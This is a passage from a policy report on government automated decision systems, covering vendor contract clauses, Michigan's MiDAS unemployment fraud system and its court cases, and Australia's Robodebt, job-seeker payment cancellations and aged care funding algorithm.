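| Turnitin AI detector (California State University) | Likelihood that AI wrote an assignment | Must review a flag before any discipline |
| Thomson Reuters UI Fraud Detect (employment department) | High, medium or low risk of fraud | Review all output and ask the claimant for documents |

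Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, developed the static risk assessment, which gives reviewers the least power. A prisoner who scores 5 cannot join the state's community re-entry programmes and will face stricter supervision on parole. To appeal the score, the prisoner must go to the county that reported the criminal record. The county could presumably correct a false conviction, but the inventory describes no way for a prisoner whose record is accurate to argue that the score is wrong. The prison system calls the tool a "second opinion" on COMPAS, whose results prison staff can change.

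The technology department's new checks were also unlikely to find missing entries, though they could remove mistaken ones. The department interviewed the agencies that had reported a high-risk system, and six of them then withdrew a total of seven entries. Some withdrawals were clearly right, such as that of a cybersecurity product that makes no decisions about people. But the department describes no similar interviews with agencies that had said they had none. It did let agencies add systems after the deadline.

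Copeland and Glaberson name two systems they believe are missing. One has led to cuts in home care for disabled people, and the other predicts the "risk" of patients in Medi-Cal, the state's health programme for people on low incomes. They point out that agencies face no penalty for leaving a system out. They also object to inventories in principle, because listing a system treats its use as normal.

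Yet people can't easily campaign against a system, or request its records, without knowing that it exists. The fraud tool's entry shows that the tool uses criminal records and mobile phone locations, which a claimant might never have guessed. According to the entry, the employment department monitors false positives (honest claims that the tool flags as suspicious), but the entry does not give the number. To find out, a claimant would need a record that the department or Thomson Reuters holds, and their contract may determine who can get it.

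### Contract terms that would open the system

Coglianese and Lampmann (2021), in *Contracting for Algorithmic Accountability*, argue that agencies should use contracts to obtain this information, because a procurement officer can add a clause without waiting for new legislation. Canada's federal government already requires some access clauses. A GovAI Coalition template requires vendors to plan for incidents, fix them and give the agency a way to monitor and audit performance. However, most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied planned to adopt only parts of the coalition's templates.

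Coglianese and Lampmann would require vendors to explain what their system is meant to achieve, and to show that it works correctly and that the agency is using it as intended. Vendors would have to hand over their test methods and results, and let affected people see the data the system used about them. They would waive any trade secret claim to this information, but could keep their source code private.

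Such a clause also protects the agency, which cannot be sure how much disclosure a court will require. Houston's school district used a company's secret algorithm to rate its teachers and relied on the ratings in deciding whom to dismiss. When the teachers' union sued, the district lacked the information to explain the ratings, and in 2017 a federal judge allowed the case to go to a jury. Other courts have required less disclosure. In 2016, Wisconsin's supreme court accepted a criminal sentence that rested partly on a COMPAS score, although the company had disclosed which variables it used but not how it weighted them.

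**Notice of model changes.** In the invented case of Joan Pryce, a retrained model raised her score and turned an approval into a refusal. A notice clause could require the vendor to warn the agency before changing the model and to run the old and new versions on the same few hundred past claims. The agency would then see the rise in scores before it refused anyone, and could adjust its threshold or reject the update. The vendor should also have to keep the old version so that an investigator can later reproduce a disputed score.

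An audit clause would let the agency or an independent expert examine the model, the logs and the vendor's tests instead of relying on the vendor's account. This matters most where wrongly flagging someone does serious harm, as in Michigan's unemployment fraud system. The right to audit should outlast the contract, because people may appeal years after a decision. An agency can do some of the testing without the vendor's help. One city that used a gunshot detector got neither test results nor advice from the vendor, so its staff devised their own measures.

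An audit of Joan's vendor would not explain why the language model left out the surgeon's remark, because a different company runs that model. The agency could require the vendor to put the same duties into its contracts with its own suppliers. A small vendor may be unable to get a large AI company to accept them, but it can still tell the agency which model and version it uses, and repeat its tests whenever the version changes.

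All four terms depend on someone negotiating a contract, so they would not apply to a free chatbot or a new feature in existing software. Three of the cities in the procurement study therefore set up an AI review that is separate from purchasing and can also cover free tools.

Bargaining power is another difficulty. Ellen Goodman, a legal scholar whom Coglianese and Lampmann cite, says procurement officers have tremendous power in these negotiations, but many of the city employees felt they had very little. Both views are plausible, because few vendors would want to lose New York as a customer, while more would accept losing a town of 50,000 people. A shared template is attractive mainly because smaller places gain some leverage if hundreds of them demand the same terms.

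### Vendors' secrets and who may see them

Vendors have real reasons for confidentiality. The vendors Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed regarded their prompts and methods of adapting models as their main advantage over competitors. They feared that rivals could use public records requests to obtain anything they wrote to an agency, and small firms often have no lawyers to contest such requests. Agencies may also want secrecy for fraud detection, because publishing the warning signs would help people avoid them. *The contractual vacuum*, an article on public purchasing of AI, accepts that some confidentiality is legitimate, but not if it prevents an agency from giving reasons, testing for equal treatment or having its decisions reviewed.

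An agency can address much of this concern by limiting who sees the sensitive material. An auditor could inspect the model at the vendor's office under a duty of confidentiality and give the agency only the findings. For lawsuits, Coglianese and Lampmann suggest that vendors agree in advance to let a judge examine trade secrets in private. Spain's supreme court similarly suggested that Civio could promise to use BOSCO's code only to check it. The contract should also state which parts of an audit report the public may read. Research cited by Coglianese and Lampmann suggests that vendors make fewer excessive claims of secrecy when they have to mark each passage they consider secret.

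Confidentiality is a much weaker reason for withholding test results, because an error rate shows how well a product performs without revealing how it works. Public buyers need to compare vendors' figures, even though a vendor may fear that its own will look bad beside a rival's.

Private inspection helps the person affected by the decision less. An auditor might confirm that the vendor's model is accurate for 95 per cent of claimants, but Joan could still be in the other 5 per cent. She would need to see her own data to find that it included a job held by a different Joan Pryce.

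## Michigan's unemployment fraud system and its contractors

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency set the rules for its fraud system itself, unlike in the New South Wales case, where the vendor had the only copy of the decision logic. Contractors advised on the rules and turned them into software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency used MiDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud, fine them and seize their tax refunds. It later reversed about 70 per cent of the fraud findings it re-examined.

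### Three contractors and one set of rules

Five former claimants sued over MiDAS in federal court in 2017, and documents and testimony from the case revealed what each company had done. The fullest account is in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

CSG Government Solutions, a Chicago consultancy, helped the state write its request for proposals and from about February 2010 ran the office that managed the project. It also reviewed how the agency handled fraud. Staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought such findings too punitive, and CSG advised the agency to reverse that culture. When an employer had not replied and the claimant had no credible figures, CSG recommended spreading the claimant's earnings evenly over the period. It proposed that the software only recommend decisions, which an examiner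 would check and could overrule only with a manager's approval. But the request for proposals required a system that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention", as the same court noted in a second ruling titled *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (2021).

FAST Enterprises, a Colorado software company, signed a contract in August 2011 to adapt its ready-made product GenTax for the agency. FAST configured almost every part of MiDAS, trained the staff and built the templates for the letters. The agency gave FAST the "logic trees", branching rules that specified what counted as fraud, and an agency manager testified that the agency alone controlled them. Witnesses disagreed about whether FAST's employees had also helped word the letters.

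SAS, a data analytics company, had a much smaller part. Its separate product searched the state's data for patterns that the agency considered suspicious and alerted investigators to them. It went live in June 2015, about eleven weeks before the agency switched off automatic fraud findings, according to *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2020).

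### From a mismatch to a seized refund

A fraud case usually began when a former employer objected to a claim, or when MiDAS found a mismatch between someone's benefits and their wages. The wage data covered whole quarters, so MiDAS divided each quarter's wages equally among its thirteen weeks. Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on a similar average. A dissenting judge in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, a federal appeals court's 2023 ruling in the claimants' case, gave the example of a woman who draws benefits in January and earns $1,300 at a new job in March. MiDAS would treat her as having earned $100 in every week of the quarter, so her January benefits would look improper. In February 2015 the agency issued a notice to Khadija Cole, one of the people who sued, stating that she had earned $733.45 in every week from early April to late June 2014. Cole said she never received the notice.

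MiDAS then issued a questionnaire. Claimants who had chosen electronic contact received a generic email telling them to check their online account, and had ten days to reply. Those who had chosen post had fourteen. The form did not contain the word "fraud". It asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, but MiDAS ignored a "no". The result depended on a second, multiple-choice question about why the claimant had felt entitled to benefits:

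| Claimant's reply | Result |
|---|---|
| No reply by the deadline | Fraud |
| Needed the money; someone else reported for them; someone else filed the claim | Fraud |
| Had not yet been paid when reporting; gave net instead of gross pay; did not understand how to report; thought the employer had reported | Repayment, but no fraud |
| Other | Case left the automatic process |

Almost everyone who claims unemployment benefits needs the money, so needing it is not evidence that a claimant lied. Fraud requires intent, and the district court found that MiDAS had no programming that could establish intent. A claimant's written explanation made no difference unless they had also ticked "Other".

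Most automatic fraud findings resulted from missed deadlines, according to a US Department of Labor investigation that the dissenting judge cited. MiDAS searched six years of past claims, so many of the people it contacted had stopped receiving benefits long before. Some had moved, and others saw no reason to open a message from an agency they no longer dealt with.

MiDAS usually made its findings at night. It then sent three notices: an explanation of the overpayment, an accusation that the claimant had deliberately misled the agency, and a statement of the sum due. The penalty was two to four times the overpayment. Patti Jo Cahoo faced a penalty of $28,380 on $7,095 in benefits, with interest at 1 per cent a month. Claimants had thirty days to appeal. After that, MiDAS sent a demand for payment, then had the state and federal tax authorities divert the claimant's refunds. If these did not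 cover the debt, the agency took part of the claimant's wages.

Kristen Mendyk's notices went to an old address. The agency collected $5,983.71 from her refunds and pay between May 2014 and July 2016, and she said she learned of the findings only when she filed another claim in 2017. She accepted that she had reported the wrong earnings but said it was a mistake. MiDAS could not distinguish a mistake from fraud on the basis of an unanswered form.

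People who did appeal had trouble finding out what they were accused of. The dissenting judge wrote that MiDAS was not accessible at appeal hearings and that there were no paper copies of its records. The notices gave a phone number for questions, but Michigan's auditor general found that the agency had left more than 90 per cent of calls to that number unanswered.

### The state re-examines its findings

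Federal officials told the agency in September 2015 that an automated system could not make fraud determinations. The agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, replied that staff had found no such limit in the regulations, although the agency had switched off the feature a few weeks earlier. In November the Department of Labor formally found that the practice broke federal law. Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, then pressed the state to review the cases.

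The best-known result came from the first batch of cases reviewed. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud and that 93 per cent of those reviewed were wrong. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the review had covered 22,427 cases, all decided automatically. The agency's later director, Julia Dale, still gave 93 per cent as the system's error rate in *UIA Director Dale's letter to the OAG* (2023).

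The final review was much larger, and the agency reversed a smaller share of the fraud findings. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the review covered 62,784 cases in which nobody had appealed. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85 per cent of these findings. In the other 22,589, the computer had started the case and then referred it to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44 per cent. The agency reversed 43,928 findings in total, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*. If the first batch is part of the 40,195, the agency reversed about 75 per cent of the remaining automatic findings.

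These are error rates for accusations of fraud. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat. They might still have had to repay those benefits, without the penalty.

### What the 44 per cent figure shows about human review

Nobody assigned the cases at random, and those that investigators handled probably differed from the start from those decided automatically. A claimant who ticked "Other" and wrote an explanation left the automatic process, while one who never opened the form stayed in it. The investigators may therefore have had more cases with real evidence, some of it against the claimant. The comparison doesn't show that investigators halved the error rate, and measuring what a reviewer adds would take a controlled experiment.

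The boundary between the categories was also unclear. MiDAS recorded the word "batch" beside any step it had taken automatically. In Mendyk's cases an employee had opened the files, but steps marked "batch" moved them from pending to closed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The agency's witness nevertheless testified that an examiner had made the decisions. If the review classified similar cases as human decisions, some of the 22,589 "referred" cases may have had very little human review.

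The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency withdrew nearly 10,000 fraud findings in cases that staff had handled. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that it had by then re-examined 14,454 of these cases and reversed 47.5 per cent. In 72 per cent of the reversals, the original finding had relied on wages averaged over a quarter. The Department of Labor had since disallowed this, so the agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often failed to do. Some of those claimants may have worked while drawing benefits, but staff had accepted a quarterly average as proof of what someone earned in a particular week.

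Examiners applied the same logic trees as MiDAS, so they had little reason to decide differently. If a claimant did not answer the questionnaire, either the computer issued a fraud finding at night or an examiner issued one during the day. Michelle Davison's file has employees' names beside every step but one. The agency had sent her questionnaire to an address where she said she no longer lived, and did not resend it after she phoned to give her new address. She won a late appeal in 2017.

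In another 15 per cent of the reversals, the agency contacted the claimant and learned something new. An examiner with enough time might have done this before accusing anyone. The 44 per cent figure is good evidence that a person working from the software's figures and bound by its rules will repeat many of its mistakes, though it cannot be used to measure how much the investigators improved on MiDAS.

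### The state pays

The first settlement came in *Zynda v. Arwood*, a federal case in which the state agreed to suspend collection and review the fraud findings. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) put the review at about 50,000 cases. By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million.

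Compensation came through the state courts. Grant Bauserman and two others sued the agency for violating their right to due process under Michigan's constitution. In 2019 the state's supreme court limited the case to people from whom the agency had first taken money on or after March 9, 2015. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the court held that the state can owe damages for violating its constitution and that governmental immunity is no defence. The Institute for Justice's *Michigan* quotes two exceptions, which apply when the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government or when another branch has already provided an adequate remedy.

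The state settled that October for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. The agency had initially estimated that up to 40,000 people were affected, but only 8,205 were eligible and 3,206 filed claims, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*. Each eligible claimant was to receive more than the state had seized from them. Because the parties settled, no trial decided whether the agency had violated the constitution.

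The agency has since settled another dispute about collecting too early. More than 23,000 workers said it had demanded repayment of pandemic-era benefits before checking whether they had protested or appealed. The settlement cost $55 million, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit* (2025).

### The officials receive immunity

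In the federal case, the claimants sued individual officials as well as companies. The district court dismissed three managers in 2021 because the evidence did not show that they had approved or knowingly accepted the unlawful policies and forms. It also dismissed the claim of Hyon Pak, one of the five claimants, after finding no constitutional injury. But it ruled that a jury should hear the case against Moffett-Massey, who had final approval of the forms, and Stephen Geskey, who headed the policy unit. Geskey testified that he had advised against the logic trees for fraud and that the agency had ignored him.

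The appeals court reversed that decision in June 2023 and gave both officials qualified immunity, which protects them from damages unless they violated clearly established law. Earlier cases required a hearing before a government stops someone's benefits, but the four remaining claimants had already stopped receiving benefits when the state used MiDAS to accuse them of fraud. They had a right to appeal during the months or years before the state took any money. The judges knew of no precedent showing that notices and appeals of this kind were inadequate, so they did not decide whether the notices were unconstitutional. They called MiDAS "difficult to defend as a matter of policy" and said they would have ruled the same way if staff had done all the work by hand.

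The dissenting judge argued that people lost their rights when MiDAS issued the determination, because it declared them guilty and imposed the penalty. On that view, the only step beforehand was the questionnaire, which did not mention fraud. This account is closer to what happened to the four claimants, none of whom used the appeals that the majority relied on. They had either not received the letters or not understood their importance. The majority replied that nobody had linked the two officials to problems with delivery or the phone lines. This is an example of the problem of many hands, since the claimants could point to a series of failures but had to prove each official's part in them.

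### FAST and CSG blame the agency

The district court dismissed the claims against SAS in August 2020 for lack of standing, because the claimants' injuries could not be traced to the company. The agency had made all the findings against the claimants before SAS's product went live, and the claimants had stopped pursuing those claims.

FAST and CSG argued that the agency had made every decision that harmed anyone. The court accepted that the agency had ultimate authority but refused to dismiss either company from the case. CSG had been hired for its expertise, so it was foreseeable that the agency would follow its advice on averaging wages and finding fraud more often. The court found FAST's argument stronger, since FAST may have had minimal control over policy. But FAST had promised in its contract that the letter templates would meet federal and state delivery requirements, and had said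 its system would comply with the law. It could not excuse itself by saying it had followed orders in good faith, because Michigan law already required the agency to designate representatives to examine claims.

Those rulings only allowed a jury to consider the companies' responsibility. The courts did not find FAST or CSG liable or order them to pay anything, and the claims were still pending when the appeals court ruled in 2023. FAST's promise of legal compliance is relevant to other agencies because it made it harder for the company to treat legality as entirely its customer's concern.

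FAST's lawyer told FOX 17 (2019) that there had never been "any allegation or finding that the MiDAS software was defective", and that any problems came from decisions about how to implement it. That is a fair description of the logic trees, which worked as the agency intended. But Government Technology reported that in July 2014 an administrative law judge had dismissed a fraud allegation because of MiDAS's "inability to read fact-finding information". Claimants were bringing records to hearings that they had already sent to the agency, which had not considered them. CSG also reported trouble converting data from the old system that year. The judge's finding does not establish whether FAST's code, the old data or the agency's instructions were at fault.

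### Deloitte's replacement

In November 2022 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency chose the consulting firm Deloitte to replace MiDAS with uFACTS, the Unemployment Framework for Automated Claim & Tax Services. Government Technology reported that the contract was worth $78 million over ten years and that FAST was among the five bidders. The parties had signed it by April 2023, when the agency's *New modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing* (2023) announced the start of installation. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* reported that Dale expected the system to be "fully functional" by 2025.

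In her 2023 letter, Dale said that Deloitte's "open system" would give the agency easier access to its own data and let it make changes quickly. Better access could help at appeal hearings, where MiDAS's records had been missing, but it would not prevent the agency from writing another bad logic tree. A law that Michigan passed after MiDAS addresses that risk more directly by prohibiting fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer identified. As the district court describes it, the law restricts what evidence can support a finding, so a finding by an examiner who merely confirmed a mismatch would apparently violate it too.

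## Australian job-seeker payments and aged care assessments

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt program used a version of Michigan's wage averaging to raise debts against welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. A Royal Commission condemned the program in 2023. By then, other government software was cancelling job seekers' payments without a decision that the law required. Since November 2025, an algorithm has set the level of older Australians' home care funding, and assessors cannot change its result.

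### Robodebt's arithmetic

Welfare recipients reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office had a figure for the whole year. Robodebt compared the two. If they did not match and the recipient could not explain why, the program divided the annual figure into 26 equal fortnights.

A hypothetical worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and spends the other half on a benefit of $550 a fortnight, correctly reporting no income. The tax record shows $26,000 for the year. The program averages this to $1,000 a fortnight and applies that figure even to the thirteen fortnights in which the worker earned nothing. If an income of $1,000 would have cut the benefit to $50, the program calculates an overpayment of $500 a fortnight and raises a debt of $6,500, although the worker owes nothing.

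The worker then had to disprove the debt, which could mean finding payslips from years earlier. As in Michigan, failing to reply counted against people, even if they had never seen the letter. iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill* puts the debts at more than $1.7 billion and the government's 2020 settlement at $1.8 billion.

The Royal Commission made two recommendations about automation in general. Recommendation 17.1 called for a consistent legal framework for it. People would be able to seek a review and read a plain-language explanation, and agencies would publish their business rules and algorithms. Recommendation 17.2 called for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, said in September 2026 that the government had accepted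 both recommendations but had not implemented either.

### How a job seeker loses a payment

The Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in 2018, penalises unemployed people who miss appointments, job interviews or other "mutual obligations". The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations sets the policy and runs the software. Another agency, Services Australia, pays the benefits. Private employment providers under contract to the department help more than two-thirds of job seekers look for work, and report them when they miss a requirement.

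| Event | Who decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missed requirement without a valid reason | Provider | One demerit |
| Third demerit | Provider, after an interview | Demerits continue, or the job seeker starts afresh |
| Fifth demerit | Services Australia, after an assessment | The job seeker enters the "Penalty Zone" or starts afresh |
| First or second failure in the Penalty Zone | Services Australia decides whether there was a reasonable excuse | Loss of one or two weeks' payment |
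| Third failure in the Penalty Zone | Services Australia decides on the excuse; software cancels the payment | Four weeks without payment, then a new application |

The department fully controlled the decision logic, so vendor secrecy did not contribute to the failures. Private providers supplied the facts, and a provider's report was enough to suspend the payment of someone in the Penalty Zone immediately, before an official had considered that person's excuse.

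### "Must" becomes "may"

Until April 2022, the law said that the head of the department *must* reduce or cancel the payment of someone who persistently failed to meet requirements without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed *must* to *may*, so an official also had to consider whether the penalty was appropriate for that person. For example, if someone missed a morning appointment without a good excuse but turned up that afternoon, the official could decide to leave the payment alone.

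The software did not change. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how an officer at Services Australia considered a job seeker's excuse and recorded the failure, and the system then cancelled the payment immediately. The officer could prevent the cancellation only by accepting the excuse. The cancellations were unlawful because neither the officer nor the computer had considered whether to cancel the payment. Automation was not in itself unlawful, because Australian social security law lets computers make decisions and treats those decisions as the department head's own.

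The software made 985 such cancellations, affecting 964 people, between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024. First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those affected but only about 16 per cent of people using the employment service. Another 45 people lost payments automatically after July 2024 under a different section of the Act, whose use the department had not yet paused.

The department had asked for the new wording, but saw it as a better description of existing practice. Its policy team assumed that the lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the amendment meant. In April 2021, Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and said a meeting was "critically important". The department replied that it did not intend to change any process, and the Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again.

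Both agencies had quality checks, but these tested whether staff followed the process, which everyone believed was lawful. Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else. The department had draft legal advice by March 2024 but did not pause cancellations until July, and told the Ombudsman only in November. The Ombudsman accepted that the position in September 2023 may have been too uncertain to justify a pause, but did not accept the delay after March. The Ombudsman considered that the department had passed the risk of being wrong on to job seekers.

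The department later reviewed each case and decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payment if an official had used the discretion properly. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that the department had recommended compensation 651 times by December 2025. If each recommendation concerned a different person, the department thought that about two-thirds of the 964 should not have lost their payments. By then it had repaid 604 people an average of about $1,445. The Ombudsman considered the approach unfair, partly because people had to supply evidence from up to three years earlier to challenge a refusal or claim further losses. Robodebt had put a similar burden on its recipients.

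### What officers did correct

Officers at Services Australia often disagreed with providers. They investigated 18,170 failures providers had reported in the Penalty Zone between April 2022 and July 2024, and rejected 27 per cent after talking to the job seeker. Illness explained about a fifth of the rejections, and confusion about the requirement another fifth. In the fifth-demerit assessments from July to September 2024, officers found that 51 per cent of people could not meet the job plans their providers had set. The main reason was information the person had not disclosed before or the provider had not recorded.

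Unlike Michigan's examiners, who worked mostly from the software's figures, these officers heard from the person and could reject the provider's report. Their review regularly changed outcomes, though their rejections may not all have been right, and the Ombudsman noticed that results depended heavily on how well people could speak for themselves. The same officers failed to correct the unlawful cancellations because nothing in their instructions or on their screens showed that the Act gave them a second decision to make.

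The system had other faults besides the cancellations. Two earlier errors had kept 1,165 people in the Penalty Zone for too long, and fixing them caused a third error, which led to 99 wrong penalties. The consulting firm Deloitte reviewed the system in 2025 and could give no assurance about the integrity of its decisions. It found that the software's logic did not match the policy or the law, and that the system had become less stable as the department changed it.

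The 2022 Act also required the head of the department to issue a "digital protections framework" covering fairness, transparency and freedom from bias. More than three years later, the framework was still a draft because the department wanted to wait for a government-wide policy on automation. The Ombudsman replied that the department could have issued the framework and revised it later.

The department accepted the recommendations that applied to it in both reports. DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025) confirms this for the second report. The Point (2026) reported that the government then set aside $44 million for the framework, largely so that human decision-makers could consider people's circumstances.

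### What an aged care assessor enters

An older person who wants government-funded help at home first has an interview with an assessor. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing hires outside organisations to do this work, under five-year contracts worth $1.5 billion, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*. The assessor enters answers about the person's physical, mental and social needs into the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then assigns the person to a funding level (there are eight for ongoing support), and another determines how urgently they need help.

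According to the aged care news site HelloCare (2025), the department says the tool is not artificial intelligence and follows rules set out in the Aged Care Rules 2025. An outsider can check such rules only if the published version is complete enough for them to work out the right level from a given set of answers.

Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* explains that experts influenced the rules by estimating how much support people with particular answers would need. It says the tool combines eleven questionnaires, each with its own error rate, and argues that the errors compound. They may, but unrelated errors can partly cancel out. The errors would add up if, for example, someone with early dementia hid their difficulties from the assessor throughout the interview. The article's stronger objection is that no study has tested how well the combined assessments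 predict the services people need.

The department's May 2025 guide let assessors accept or adjust the tool's results, but when the new home support programme began that November, assessors could no longer adjust them. HelloCare (2026) reported that the department removed this override without consultation or announcement. It also reported that Lynda Henderson, who had served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the result a betrayal of what the group had intended.

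An assessor who thinks the level is wrong can correct a mistaken answer. If the answers are accurate, the assessor can change the level only by recording a false answer.

A review may not help either. Chaney wrote in The New Daily's *We said 'never again' after Robodebt* that reviewers in the department and at the Administrative Review Tribunal can only order a new assessment, after which the system is used to decide again. For example, a hypothetical widower can wash, dress and walk to the shops but regularly leaves the gas on. If the first assessor forgot to record this, a second assessment may raise his funding. If both assessors record it but the algorithm gives it too little weight, his funding level will stay the same.

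### The case for a fixed result

The department argues that aged care money is limited and that a standard method distributes it consistently and fairly. This argument is serious because many contracted organisations carry out the assessments. Without a common rule, two people with identical needs could receive different funding because one had a more generous assessor. Assessors who meet a struggling family would also find it easier to raise a funding level than to lower one, and each increase would leave less money for people still waiting.

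The algorithm makes only part of the process consistent. Assessors still have to judge whether someone "needs some help" or "needs a lot", and two of them may enter different answers for the same person. The department could let assessors override the algorithm's result and require written reasons when they do. It could then see which assessors override it unusually often, and which kinds of case lead many assessors to do so.

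Sam Rae, the aged care minister, also defended the new system in August 2026, saying that it was fairer and that the median wait for an assessment was now under a month, whereas some people had waited up to ten months under the old one (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Minister Butler, doorstop*, 2026). Shorter waits are a benefit, though much of the gain may come from hiring more assessors or organising them better. Allowing an override at the end of the process would not necessarily lengthen the wait at the start.

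Rae also said that people had sought reviews of less than half a per cent of about 250,000 assessments in the first half of the year. This is weak evidence that the assessments are accurate, because many applicants are frail and have little reason to request a review that can only send them back to the same algorithm. Michigan reversed most of the fraud findings it re-examined, although nobody had appealed against them. Lauren Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that requests for review have risen nearly sixfold.

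Nobody has measured how often the tool is wrong. The Ombudsman's investigation, published in October 2026 and summarised in EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), did not test the clinical results. The department cited 22,000 trials of the questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

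### How far the government has moved

The Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably and had complied with neither of the Royal Commission's recommendations on automation. The department published information about the funding algorithm three weeks before the report came out. The Ombudsman welcomed this but did not yet know whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce a result.

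The main recommendation was a law allowing officials to substitute their own decision when the tool's result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to a narrower route for complex cases. The government expects a review for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. When reporters asked in August who would decide these cases, Rae promised clinical input but said the government was still working out the details.

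Who can use this route depends on how officials define an exceptional case. A definition limited to rare medical conditions would exclude the widower with the gas stove. If the definition includes any case in which an experienced assessor can explain why the level is unsafe, the route could work almost like an override, but more slowly.

The Senate has passed a bill requiring the aged care assessment tool to "support, not replace" assessors' professional judgement. The lower house had not passed the bill when iTnews reported on it in *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* (2026). In November, a Senate committee called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026).

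The government has also widened its own inquiries. In June, SBS News' *'Never seen anything so complicated'* (2026) reported that the government had quietly begun a rapid review. In August, Rae said the review was focusing on how the system sets priorities, and would not promise to examine funding levels. By October, the government had announced an independent review of both the priority system and funding levels, and it expects to publish the report in the first half of 2027.

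### Letting a computer use discretion

The government's 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme takes a different approach to the problem that made the job-seeker cancellations unlawful, as it would expressly allow computers to make "evaluative determinations". iTnews reports that the explanatory memorandum defines these to include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind. The bill would largely settle, for this scheme, whether an official must exercise a discretion personally.

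The government has spoken of automating "low-value, routine claims" with clearly defined criteria. Edward Santow, a former human rights commissioner, and Sarah Sacher would have fewer concerns about a bill limited to such claims. But they wrote for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) that the bill would also let a computer decide what support a disabled person needs. The bill requires guidance on automation but does not specify its content.

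A more senior officer can currently review important decisions. For automated decisions, a bill that Parliament was debating in mid-June 2026 would replace this review with a power for the agency's chief executive to intervene. Santow and Sacher point out that in immigration, where a similar power replaced internal review, officials use it only in highly exceptional cases. A chief executive also could not personally examine thousands of funding plans, so participants would depend on staff to select the cases worth considering.

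### Proposals for every agency

Kate Chaney MP introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill on 7 September 2026 to implement recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 across the federal government. According to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), agencies would have to disclose where they use automation, high-risk decisions would need human oversight and an override, and people would have a right to a fast review. Organisations representing older and disabled people called for similar safeguards. Chaney also cites a survey in which more than 80 per cent of respondents were uncomfortable with automated government decisions, but all of the roughly 760 respondents were from one electorate. The bill is a private member's bill, so it will need the government's support to pass the lower house.

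The government has put the Attorney-General in charge of preparing its own framework. A public consultation ran from November 2024 to January 2025 and drew 41 submissions. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) lists what participants wanted, including notice that an agency has used automation, a clear explanation, and a person who can replace an incorrect decision. They accepted some exceptions, such as for national security. In the accompanying survey, 85 per cent thought it very important that a human could fix an error, though only twenty people replied.

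The Australian information commissioner's office checked the websites of 23 agencies authorised to use automated decision-making and found that only four disclosed using it, iTnews reports. None had published a policy on how they used it. A separate duty will require agencies to mention certain automated decisions in their privacy policies.

### What the Ombudsman can inspect

Both of the Ombudsman's job-seeker reports relied on what the agencies provided. The employment department said it had consulted other agencies about the 2022 amendment but gave no evidence of this, so the Ombudsman could not establish whether anyone had warned the department. The department also could not produce reliable figures on the outcomes of complaints about providers.

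The Royal Commission found that officials misled the Ombudsman about Robodebt, and noted that the Auditor-General could enter agencies' computer systems directly while the Ombudsman could not. A bill introduced when Mark Dreyfus was Attorney-General would give the Ombudsman direct access too. iTnews reported at the time that investigators would be able to log in remotely with an account or a laptop that the agency supplied. Public servants would have a duty to assist, and withholding reasonable help would be an offence. An agency could refuse access that posed an unacceptable security risk to its records.

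With such access, an investigator could check whether an agency had provided every relevant email, or look up what an officer saw before a payment stopped. The missing discretion would still have been hard to find, because the system's records would have shown it working as designed. To notice it, the investigator would have had to compare the screens with the amended Act. If an agency buys a score from a vendor, an account on the agency's system may not give access to the vendor's records.

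## The UK Home Office tool that recommends immigration enforcement

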